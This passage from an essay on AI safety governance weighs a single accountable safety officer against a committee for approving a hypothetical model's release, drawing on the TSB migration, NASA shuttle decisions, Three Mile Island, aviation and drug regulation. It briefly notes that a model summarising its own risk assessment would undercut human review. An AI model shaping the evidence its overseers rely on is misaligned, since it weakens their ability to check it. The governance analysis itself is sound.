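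Abarca did not make the final decision, however. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) on the bank itself describes a series of approvals in April 2018:

| Date | Who decided | What they approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | The board | Giving Lloyds notice, which ended the option of running on a copy of Lloyds' system |
| 18 April | The board | Creating a sub-committee that could authorise the move |
| 19 April | The sub-committee | Letting a group of executives, the Executive Gold Team, begin |
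| 20 April | The Executive Gold Team | Starting to move the data |
| 22 April | The sub-committee | Finishing the move and going live |

The 972-page memo given to the board for its 18 April meeting contained a recommendation to proceed, opinions from the risk and audit teams, and attestations from the heads of TSB's business areas that their areas were ready. The twelve attestations were identical except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS, and four were still unfinished when the board met.

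That paragraph relied on a letter SABIS had sent Abarca on 5 April. SABIS wrote that it felt "comfortable" about the tests still to come, and that three of its four most important suppliers had confirmed they were ready. It had asked for those confirmations only the day before. Of the four it eventually received, all but one mentioned unfinished tests or tasks. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter before he signed his attestation on 17 April, in which he told the board, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The letter was not in the board's papers.

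The data arrived safely, but customers could not get into their accounts. Online banking failed, phone lines and branches filled up, and TSB did not return to normal until 10 December. In just under a year, the bank received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in redress, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022). The two regulators together fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. Four months later the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, about a tenth of his income in the tax year before the move, after a 30% discount for settling.

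### Did naming Abarca improve the decision?

Some evidence suggests that naming one accountable person improved the decision. TSB had first planned to move in November 2017, and the PRA found that Abarca was "instrumental" in postponing it. The bank also had a detailed system for collecting evidence before anybody signed. The project might have gone worse without a named owner, though nobody can test this.

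Even so, naming Abarca didn't ensure that he asked SABIS the obvious questions, and it may have made other people less careful. The board and other executives relied on Abarca to vouch for SABIS, Abarca relied on SABIS, and SABIS relied on its suppliers. Each could point to an assurance from someone closer to the work, but the suppliers' assurances were partly hopes about tests that had not finished. In the bank's published response to an independent review (TSB, 2019), the board defended its decision partly by saying that it had considered attestations from executives and assurances from suppliers. A signature can therefore make a decision less careful if the people who read it treat it as a substitute for the evidence.

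The same could easily happen with Kestrel. The officer might write that an outside evaluator is satisfied with the biology safeguards, and the chief executive might approve the release because the officer has signed. Unless the officer attached the evaluator's email, which would take a minute, nobody would notice that it said "we expect no problems once the remaining tests are done".

The decision that probably did the most harm at TSB had no clear owner. The new system used two data centres, which were supposed to share the load. Around the end of February 2018, TSB accepted a proposal from SABIS to test online banking in only one of them. The FCA thinks testing both would probably have revealed the fault that later locked customers out, while the PRA says only that TSB lost an opportunity to find it. Staff regarded the change as purely technical, made it informally, and did not document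 it or report it to the board.

Abarca headed the IT function, but the PRA's list of his failings covers how he supervised SABIS and omits this decision. Statements of responsibilities are useful for assigning large, foreseeable risks but less useful for catching a small technical choice that turns out to matter. The PRA's lesson was that senior managers must recognise when a specialist decision is theirs to take and when to escalate it, explain its risks to colleagues who lack the expertise, and record it. At Kestrel's company, cutting attempts per biology problem from three hundred to three would be this kind of choice.

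TSB's leaders had also made the kind of commitments that Lerner and Tetlock warn about. Before the bank had finished its revised plan, it announced a new date of early 2018 for the move, and in February Sabadell told investors that it would happen on 21 April. The PRA warned TSB repeatedly that spring and asked it to explain which risks it had accepted and why. In principle this was good process accountability, since a well-informed outsider was asking for reasons before the decision. By then, though, the bank had already announced the date, and the board was satisfied that it had dealt with the PRA's concerns.

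Naming Abarca clearly helped the regulators establish responsibility afterwards. The PRA could identify his duty, the letter he relied on and the questions he should have asked, the kind of detail Thompson wants from an inquiry. But this took five years, and people disagreed about the blame in the meantime. Williams (2019), in *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown*, reports that the independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May criticised both the IT chief and the board. The board disputed parts of the review. According to Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019), one board member at the time said that, if the findings were right, SABIS had "rolled the dice" on testing and the board had never been told.

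### The scapegoat objection

Critics of accountable officers worry that a company will appoint one mainly to have somebody to punish. The blame-shifting experiments in Zurich show that people can avoid blame for a decision by delegating it. Kestrel's chief executive could refuse the safety officer's request for more testers and then, after a disaster, dismiss the officer for having signed the form. The next officer would learn to write longer memos as protection against blame.

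The usual reply is that accountability is fair only if the officer also has the authority to stop the project, the information to know when to stop it, and a budget to find out more. Without these, the officer can't do much to improve the decision either, however much they fear the consequences. At most, they can put warnings on file, which protects the officer but leaves Kestrel as dangerous as before.

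On this test, the PRA's case against Abarca was reasonably fair. He did not control the board's vote, but he could have refused to sign, and it is hard to imagine the board going ahead if its IT chief would not vouch for the supplier. He knew that some tests were unfinished, and he could have asked SABIS for more evidence. The PRA fined him for steps he had failed to take and did not treat the failed move as proof of fault. It did not find that he had acted dishonestly or recklessly. In its case against the bank, the PRA also criticised the board's lack of challenge.

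The duty to take reasonable steps therefore partly answers the objection, because it protects a manager who did the job properly but was unlucky. But regulators rarely investigate a computer migration that goes well. An executive at another bank may have relied on an equally vague letter, had better luck and received a bonus. If only failures lead to an inquiry, whether a manager's process is examined depends on the outcome, and the investigators may have outcome bias as well. An AI company could reduce this problem by having an outsider examine a few randomly chosen approvals each year, whether or not anything went wrong.

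A badly designed role may also put off the people a company most needs. Most firms told the PRA that the regime had not stopped them recruiting people with the right skills, but some of those it consulted had difficulty attracting candidates from outside finance, particularly in information technology. Demand for such people was high anyway, so the regime may not have been the main reason. A good candidate for Kestrel's safety officer would still be wise to ask, before accepting, whether the officer can stop a release without the chief executive's agreement, see the raw test results and speak to the testers alone. The candidate would also be wise to ask whether there is money for another month of tests, and who can take it away.

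## What can go wrong when the decision depends on one person?

Even an officer who received good answers to all of these questions could be in hospital when Kestrel's test results arrive. Key-person risk is the danger that a function fails because it depends on one individual. Illness is the simplest case, but the officer may also resign, run out of time to read, keep making the same mistake, give in to the chief executive or act dishonestly. A committee protects a company well against some of these failures but hardly at all against others.

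### When the officer is away

Some of the best evidence on sudden absence comes from *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020), which matched the hospital records of chief executives with the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. A ten-day hospital stay reduced a firm's operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely. Even a short stay can mean a long absence, as employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who were not hospitalised.

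The chief executive's absence itself probably did the damage. Bennedsen and colleagues found similar effects when they looked only at illnesses that stress does not cause, so it is unlikely that the results came from failing firms making their chief executives ill. They also found similar effects when they looked only at the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment, which suggests that the results did not come from chief executives putting off operations until a quiet, unprofitable year.

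For other senior managers, who are closer to a safety officer in rank, the effect was about half as large. It was larger than average in fast-growing firms and in industries with highly educated staff, and AI companies fit both descriptions. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2010), an earlier working paper by the same economists, found that firms did worse after a chief executive died but not after a board member did. This fits the idea that a group copes better with losing a member than a firm does with losing its leader. However, board members do much less of a firm's daily work, so the difference may have little to do with groups.

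The comparison with AI safety is loose in other ways. According to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen worked, the firms were small and medium-sized. More importantly, the study measured profit, and a missing safety officer might raise profits for a while because nobody would be there to delay a launch.

To see more clearly how a committee would help, suppose each person at Kestrel's company is unavailable on 12% of working days, or about 30 days a year, and one person's absence doesn't make another's more likely.

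| Who must be available? | Share of days on which the decision has to wait |
|---|---|
| One officer | 12% |
| The officer or a deputy | 1.4% |
| Any three of a committee of five | 1.4% |
| Two people who must both approve | 23% |
| All five members of a committee | 47% |

One named deputy protects the company against absence just as well as a committee of five with a quorum of three would, and requires fewer people. Both arrangements would work less well in August, when many people are on holiday at once. Absence is a bigger problem when several people must all agree. Anthropic's policy mentions no deputy for either of the two people who must approve a risk report, and this gap matters most during a training run.

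A deputy also creates a new risk that the chief executive will wait for the officer's holiday and then ask the deputy. At the error rates used earlier, one officer approves 30% of unsafe models. If Kestrel is unsafe and the company can take it to both people but needs only one approval, the chance of approval rises to 51%. So the deputy should have no power to reverse the officer's refusal without new evidence.

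### When the officer leaves

A departing officer takes away knowledge that the company may not have written down. Suppose an officer approved a model called Kestrel in March only because the company had promised to restrict biology questions to vetted users, and she thought the case for release was barely adequate. She resigns in May. In June her successor finds a form marked only "approved" and assumes that Kestrel 1.1 is fine too.

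Written reasons would help more than a committee here. The officer could record which evidence persuaded her, what nearly changed her mind and what should lead the company to reconsider. Committee members might remember some of this, but people remember meetings differently and tend to forget the doubts once a launch has gone well.

Anthropic has publicly announced one change of Responsible Scaling Officer, from Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan in October 2024. The handover was orderly, and McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer, so Kaplan could ask him about past decisions. The current policy describes the post but doesn't name the holder, so readers can't tell from it whether Kaplan still has the job. If the policy named the officer and was updated with each change, outsiders could notice if the post were empty.

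OpenAI's changes were harder to follow. Its Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an April 2025 article in the newsletter Obsolete, reports that OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024 without announcing it publicly. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down about eight months later. Candela announced on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a healthcare team.

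Moving decisions from an officer to a committee leaves much the same key-person risk if the committee relies heavily on its chair, as OpenAI's SAG does. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had brought all its safety governance under the SAG and spread the Preparedness work across several teams. The spokesperson described the SAG's new chair, Sandhini Agarwal, as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", which included deciding which safeguards were necessary.

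Committees can also lose members quickly. When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it included five of the company's technical and safety leaders. By April 2025, two of the five had left the company and a third, Mądry, had changed jobs. A dispute with management or an offer from a rival can easily give several members a reason to leave at the same time.

A whole team can also depend on one or two people and be disbanded when they leave. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, in the same month that both its leaders left. It also broke up its AGI readiness team after Miles Brundage, the senior adviser who led it, resigned.

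In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this the next day. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers both accounts, and in both, separate senior staff now lead the work on biological risks and on cyberattacks. The dispute is partly about whether that arrangement still counts as a team. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) notes that OpenAI had recruited the team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic only about five months before the reported dissolution. Goryachev argues that busy senior people who share a duty will usually put it behind a launch that has a deadline and an owner.

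His warning is plausible, but OpenAI says these leaders all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, so one person does oversee the work. Constantin's objection is harder to answer. No single team now looks at all the risks together, and two separate groups could both miss a danger that combines biology with hacking. The SAG could go on meeting as before and still receive worse evidence if the company breaks up the staff who prepare its papers.

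Losing an officer isn't always bad, however. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) studied how share prices reacted when chief executives died, and concluded that many chief executives reduce the value of their firms. Firms' value tended to rise when old chief executives died. Share prices are a poor guide to safety, but a company shouldn't write its rules as if the current officer were irreplaceable.

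An officer's resignation can also be a useful warning. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned, he said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A board could learn about such concerns earlier by interviewing every departing officer without the chief executive present.

### Too much to read

The 972-page memo that went to TSB's board would take 32 hours to read at two minutes a page. An officer might have to fit that much reading around other duties and, like McCandlish and Kaplan, another senior job. Anthropic was also looking for a head of responsible scaling when it announced Kaplan's appointment, which suggests it did not expect him to do all the work himself.

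A committee of five could divide the same file and finish in about six and a half hours each, but the company would still be relying on one reader for each page. If every member read everything, the total would be 162 hours. A committee makes more hours available without reducing the number a proper check needs.

Officers who are short of time may rely on summaries, which an AI model can write in seconds. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". An officer who used Kestrel to summarise Kestrel's risk assessment would be trusting the model under assessment. A committee that used the same summary would have the same problem.

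The officer could note in the written reasons which parts of the assessment they read in full. This would take a few minutes and would let the board notice overload before it caused a mistake. The company should also agree beforehand to delay the launch if the officer hasn't finished reading.

### The same mistake every time

Suppose a tired officer misses 30% of unsafe models more or less at random. If she reviews them again after a night's sleep, and her second judgement is independent of her first, she will miss only 9% both times. Suppose another officer, a network-security engineer, recognises every danger except biological ones, which account for 30% of unsafe models. He will miss the same 30% however many times he reviews them.

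Adding a virologist to a committee could remove that blind spot if the other members can't outvote her, but adding four more network-security engineers would not. A deputy who knows biology could help just as much, but only if she reads every assessment and writes down her own verdict. If she acts only when the officer is away, the blind spot remains for the rest of the year.

Replacing the officer from time to time limits how long one person's blind spot can last. The one-year terms on OpenAI's SAG could have this effect. But replacement also loses experience, which may be valuable. In INSEAD's summary of the hospital study, firms lost more when the absent chief executive was experienced. A year is also a short time to learn how a company's tests go wrong, particularly if only a few major models come up for approval.

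An officer's attitude to risk matters as well as their knowledge. If an officer who accepts a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe is replaced by one who accepts one in a thousand, the company accepts ten times as much risk without anyone changing its policy. A committee would probably change more gradually, since most of its members would stay. But the board could deal with the problem directly by writing down how much risk it will accept and asking each officer to explain any departure from that figure.

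### Pressure from the person who can dismiss the officer

An officer who refuses to approve Kestrel may have to consider whether they will still have a job in April. Anthropic's policy commits the company to keeping the position of RSO, and only the board can approve changes to the policy, so the chief executive can't abolish the job alone. But nothing in the policy prevents him from giving it to someone else.

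Anthropic's share structure affects how much protection the board could offer. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The prospectus for that sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), describes a special share for a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. The co-founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board.

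Wise (2026) concludes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody can outvote these seven people. That is true of ordinary shareholder votes, but the special share carries no vote on the board majority, which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if they act together with the employees, but says the Trust would run the company once enough founders had left. Control of Anthropic therefore depends partly on which individuals stay. Nolan's article also lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks that Anthropic disclosed to investors.

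These arrangements could make an RSO stronger or weaker, depending on who holds the post. Kaplan described himself as a co-founder in his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023) to the US Senate, so he is presumably one of the seven. A co-founder has his own standing, and the chief executive would find it awkward to dismiss him. But he also has old ties to the other founders and a large interest in the company's success. An RSO from outside the group might be more willing to disagree with the founders, but would have less protection from them.

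The usual remedy is to require the board's consent for dismissal. At Anthropic, this would protect the RSO more if a majority of the directors elected by the Trust had to agree, because the board's chair and the chief executive both belong to the founders' group. The rule should also cover reassignment and cuts to the officer's pay, staff or budget. For example, OpenAI reassigned Mądry to work on AI reasoning, a respectable job for a researcher. Obsolete offers no evidence that OpenAI did this to stop him from opposing a release, but a company with that aim could do the same.

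A committee makes such pressure more visible. If three of five members oppose Kestrel, the chief executive has to persuade or replace one of them to win a majority, and replacing a member just before the vote would look suspicious. If all five oppose it, he has to persuade or replace three. Short terms like those on OpenAI's SAG weaken this advantage, so committee members need the same protection as an officer.

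Protecting the officer from dismissal can also keep a careless or needlessly obstructive one in place. The board should be able to meet within days to consider a dismissal, and the deputy could act in the meantime. If the chief executive could suspend the officer before the board met, the protection would be of little use in the week of a launch.

### An officer who breaks the rules

The officer may also be the person misbehaving. They might leave an alarming result out of the file, punish the tester who found it, or approve a contract with a firm they have invested in. At Anthropic, the RSO has unusual control over how such conduct comes to light, because the RSO both interprets the policy and receives reports that somebody has broken it.

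Anthropic has some safeguards. Staff can send their reports to at least one executive who doesn't work under the RSO, and if a report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. The company promises to protect people from retaliation for making reports. The board also receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate, which makes it harder to hide a complaint by dismissing it. In February 2026 Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Being able to ask informally should help a tester who has seen a rushed test and isn't sure whether it broke a rule.

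These are good rules, but the policy doesn't require the board member to be independent of the founders, two of whom sit on the board. One of the Trust's directors would be a better choice. The procedure also covers only breaches of the policy, and the most dangerous mistake may be an honest one. A tester who thinks the RSO followed every step but still misjudged Kestrel has to raise it as internal criticism of the risk report, and the RSO is one of the two people who decide what to do about that criticism.

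A dishonest committee member would usually have to deceive or recruit several colleagues, which makes misconduct harder. But a committee offers little protection if the dishonest person prepares the file that everyone else reads. Members may also be reluctant to report a colleague whose vote they will need later.

Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest, deals with some of these cases before anyone has to complain. Anthropic requires the outsiders who review its risk reports, and everyone above them in their own organisation, to have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. No company could apply that standard to its own officer, who draws a salary from it and often owns its shares.

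A narrower rule could require the officer to step aside when a complaint concerns them, when they have a personal stake in a contract, or when they led the training of the model under review. Even this would be demanding, because a chief science officer who stepped aside from every model he had helped to build might never decide on one. That is a strong argument against giving the safety post to a senior technical executive, although few other people understand the models as well. The deputy would decide in the officer's place, so the officer should not control the deputy's pay and promotion.

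## How do other hazardous industries assign the decision?

Companies that fly spacecraft, run reactors or make medicines must also decide who can approve something dangerous. Several of these industries changed their rules after people died, and official inquiries recorded who advised, who decided and who was never told.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to close the joint, but they stiffen in the cold.

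NASA had a careful approval process. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and managers reviewed the certificates at successive levels. Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, oversaw the last review.

According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's engineers held a telephone conference with NASA the evening before the launch to present their evidence about how cold affected the seals. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight.

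Managers at Marshall criticized the evidence, which did have gaps. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for delay, admitted that he could not quantify the danger, and somebody pointed out that soot had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation to delay but said he would not launch against it, so in practice Thiokol had a veto.

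Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund and Joe Kilminster, reversed the recommendation, and Kilminster read the new one to NASA. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

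Lund later explained, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Contractors normally had to prove that they were ready. When the evidence is inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case loses, so this reversal probably mattered more than any of the charts did.

Moore never heard about the argument. Reinartz's deputy suggested telling Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager one level below Moore, but Reinartz decided against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, spoke to Aldrich at about 11:30 pm and told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. Mulloy did not mention the seals, because he thought his own level had resolved that question. He had also waived a launch restriction on the joint for six flights in a row without Moore or Aldrich knowing.

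Engineers at Thiokol, a NASA contractor, openly objected to launching Challenger for hours before their managers overruled them, although people often cite the disaster as a case of groupthink. Thiokol could have stopped the launch by standing by its initial recommendation against it, but it depended on NASA for business. The commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers gave way to please a major customer.

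Reinartz's question came too late to be much use, because a vice-president had already given the company's answer and an engineer who disagreed would have had to contradict his bosses in front of their customer. Hardy and William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that they would have opposed the launch if they had known how many of Thiokol's engineers were against it. They might have found out if someone had asked each engineer by name before the managers spoke.

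### Columbia and the independent authority

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, and managers refused. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers expected engineers to prove that there was a danger, but left them without the images that could have proved it. The burden of proof had been reversed in the same way before the Challenger accident in 1986. The team managing Columbia's mission spent three minutes on the engineers' damage assessment, and the safety staff in the meetings were largely silent.

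The Challenger inquiry had asked NASA for an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up a new safety office, but its head did not get that authority. Safety staff at NASA's centres still drew much of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. The shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget and safety requirements, and could grant itself exceptions to those requirements.

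The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, in Warwick's report for the aviation magazine Flight International. Only the new authority could waive a technical requirement, so the programme could still choose a launch date but could not relax a safety rule to meet it.

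The new authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly. This matters because before Challenger, the booster project had not classed damage to the O-rings as an anomaly, so Aldrich never learned of it through the system for reporting anomalies. Ruling that Kestrel 1.1 is not a new model could have the same effect.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took its ideas partly from organisations with better records. The US Navy's reactor programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves at least eight years. When nobody offers a minority opinion, its managers have to examine the question critically. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets had a failure probability of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The board credited the independent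 checks for the difference, although the two groups of rockets may have differed in other ways.

A task force had suggested in 2002 that an independent safety group hold one of "three keys" to a launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others. The board called this imperfect but agreed that an independent group needed the power to stop flight preparations.

### STS-121

Three years later, NASA launched the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121 even though its safety chief and its chief engineer had both recommended against it. The dispute was about the ice/frost ramps, pieces of foam on the external fuel tank that could break off and hit the shuttle.

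NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006) describes how the agency decided to launch. The review took two days, in a room that held about 250 people. Programme manager Wayne Hale put the ramps in the highest risk category because he thought the risk was too great for him to accept himself, so the question had to go to senior management. Mulloy had done the opposite in 1986. In the final poll, everyone on the review board was in favour of launching except safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese. The decision went to NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, who approved the launch.

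Others shared O'Connor and Scolese's concerns. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that a propulsion engineering group had called the risk "probable" and "unacceptable". According to Spaceflight Now, no shuttle had flown with a system formally classified as an "unacceptable risk".

Griffin rejected the word "probable" because shuttles had made 114 flights with these ramps and the ramps had never destroyed one. This was a weak argument. If the risk was the same on every flight, that record is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as 2.6% per flight, or about a one in three chance of losing a shuttle over the 16 remaining flights. The Columbia board had also criticised NASA for relying on past success. Griffin did plan to fly only a few times before replacing the ramps, and at 2.6% per flight the risk over three flights would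 be about 8%.

Griffin had a better argument about the consequences, which was that foam from the tank would endanger the shuttle on its return but not on the way up. If inspection in orbit found serious damage, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station for about 82 days, and a second shuttle could be ready to fetch them in under 50. So Griffin accepted a risk to the vehicle and the programme, but did not believe he was risking the crew.

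On the certificate of readiness, each of the two dissenters wrote that he was "no-go" but did not object to the decision to fly. In a joint statement (NASA, 2006), they said that they wanted a new ramp design first but believed the crew could return safely. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* reports that they accepted the launch because of the shelter and the rescue flight.

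Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely 13 days later, but it probably would have done so even if the dissenters had been right about the ramps, so the way NASA decided is more informative than the result. One official had the final authority in both 1986 and 2006. Moore did not know about the objections to the 1986 launch, whereas Griffin spent two days listening to the objections in 2006 and then had to defend his decision to reporters.

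Griffin treated both objections as advice (in his words, "Advisors advise"), so O'Connor and Scolese had less power than the Columbia board wanted an independent authority to have. He also openly considered the schedule. The shuttles were due to retire in 2010, and he worried that a delay would force NASA to rush several flights at the end. He thought it was his job to weigh this, while O'Connor and Scolese should worry only about the upcoming flight. That is a sensible division of work, but it allowed the person who felt the schedule pressure to overrule their objections.

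### Three Mile Island and the five commissioners

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had five members with equal authority. President Carter set up the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. It recommended replacing the NRC's five members with a single administrator.

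The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island doubted that the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could manage a crisis as a group. During the accident, the commissioners, their field offices and the people at the plant had communicated badly. The inquiry also doubted that the commissioners could manage the agency, since they were unclear about their role. One member of the inquiry complained, in Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, that collegial bodies delay decisions while "searching for the lowest common denominator of agreement".

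The inquiry also found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. For example, the agency could label a problem "generic" if it affected several plants, and then license each plant without solving it. The inquiry hoped an outside administrator, free to reorganise the staff, would change such habits. This was a weaker reason for having one leader, because a single administrator can favour the industry as easily as five commissioners can.

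The Kemeny Commission wanted the administrator to work with an oversight committee of up to 15 people, and it proposed a stronger role for the existing committee of reactor safety experts. The experts would stay part-time, because full-time government jobs might make them less independent. They could not refuse a licence, but they could raise any safety issue in a licensing case and require a formal answer.

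GAO's *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 1980 study by Congress's audit agency, compared ways to lead the commission's work. A single administrator would solve the leadership problem, but policy might change abruptly with each new one. A stronger commission would bring more deliberation to regulatory questions. Under a third option, a commission would make policy and an administrator would run the agency.

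Carter chose something close to the split, but inside one agency. The White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980) left safety policy, rules and the judging of licence cases to all five commissioners, because these "should have collegial deliberation". It put the chairman in charge of nearly everything else, including the staff. A majority of the five would settle any disagreement about whether something was a matter of policy. The chairman also needed the commission's approval for some key appointments, such as the director of reactor regulation. Office heads would work under the chairman but could take a safety concern straight to the commission.

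In an emergency the chairman would act alone, under plans the commission had approved in advance. The law had previously barred the five commissioners from delegating their emergency powers to any one member. Under the new rules, the chairman must keep the others informed as far as the emergency allows and give them a complete report afterwards (U.S. Code, 2010).

A later opinion piece in City Journal also calls for a single administrator, but on the grounds that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves new reactors too slowly. This administrator would report to the Secretary of Energy, whereas the Kemeny Commission wanted an independent agency. Putting one person in charge lets an agency change direction faster, but whether it becomes safer depends on who appoints that person and why.

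### The airline's accountable executive

American safety management rules require every airline to name an accountable executive. This person has final authority over the airline's operations, controls the money and staff those operations need, and remains ultimately responsible for safety even when others do the work. International standards have a similar requirement. The role resembles that of Britain's named bank managers, except that one person answers for the whole operation.

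An airline's accountable executive is usually its chief executive. This has an advantage over a separate safety post, because the chief executive cannot blame someone else for refusing to fund more inspections. But the same person also answers for the airline's profits, much as OpenAI's chief executive answers for revenue as well as releases.

Guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, pairs the executive with a safety review board of senior managers. The board checks whether the airline is meeting its safety targets and has enough resources for safety work. The safety manager attends as an adviser. Smaller groups deal with particular hazards.

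At U.S. airlines, a flight can leave only if the captain and a dispatcher on the ground both sign the release, and each may sign only if they both believe the flight can be made safely. The accountable executive and the board do not decide on individual flights. The dispatcher can see weather along the whole route, and the captain will be on the plane. Once the plane is in the air, the captain has the final say.

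### Batches and trials of medicines

A drug company in the European Union cannot sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person has certified it. EU law requires every manufacturer to have at least one, who must have practical experience and a degree in a relevant subject such as pharmacy or chemistry. The Qualified Person certifies that the company made and tested the batch according to the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation. They may rely on colleagues' work, but they remain responsible for the certification, and a sales director cannot sign in their place. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects these duties.

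The Qualified Person is probably the purest example of an accountable officer, but decides only whether each batch matches what the regulators approved. The Qualified Person does not decide whether the medicine's benefits justify its side effects. For many new medicines, a committee of experts from the member states has already advised on that question, and the European Commission has granted the authorisation.

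A company running a clinical trial has to decide whether to continue it before anyone knows whether the drug works. In many large trials, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians makes a recommendation, and the company decides. While the trial is running, the committee can compare the patients who received the drug with those who did not. The company and the doctors treating the patients normally cannot see this comparison, so that early results do not influence how they run the trial.

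The committee usually agrees in advance how strong the evidence must be before it recommends stopping, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If it tested a useless drug five times, each time accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%. Committees therefore demand much stronger evidence early in a trial. But they can still use their judgement, particularly when patients seem to be coming to harm.

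In December 2006 the committee monitoring a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 patients found that 82 of those taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. The committee recommended stopping, and Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug almost immediately, although it had spent around $800 million on it. The decision was Pfizer's, but continuing would have been hard to justify once independent experts had told the company that the drug seemed to be killing people.

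### Why the arrangements differ

| Decision | Who decides | How settled is the test? | How much time is there? | Who could be harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a batch of medicine | One Qualified Person | Regulators have approved the specification | Days or weeks | Patients |
| Stop a drug trial | The company, on a committee's recommendation | Partly agreed in advance | Days | Trial participants |
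| Send off an airliner | The captain and the dispatcher | Mostly fixed rules | Hours | Passengers, crew and people below |
| Launch a shuttle | One senior NASA official | Many rules, but disputed evidence | Weeks, then hours | Mainly the crew |
| Respond to a nuclear accident | The NRC's chairman | Plans exist, but events may not fit them | Minutes or hours | People near the plant |
| Write nuclear safety rules | Five commissioners | The commissioners are setting it | Months or years | People near any plant |

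It is easier to give the decision to one person when the test is well settled. A Qualified Person's certificate for a batch of medicine is fairly easy to check, because another chemist can test the batch against the same specification. These industries rely more on groups when people still have to decide what counts as safe enough, as they do when writing nuclear rules or approving new medicines.

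The need for speed is another reason to give a decision to one person. The clearest example is the NRC, whose five commissioners kept the slower decisions and gave the urgent ones to their chairman. A clinical trial committee also has to act quickly, but its members can agree beforehand on what would make them stop the trial.

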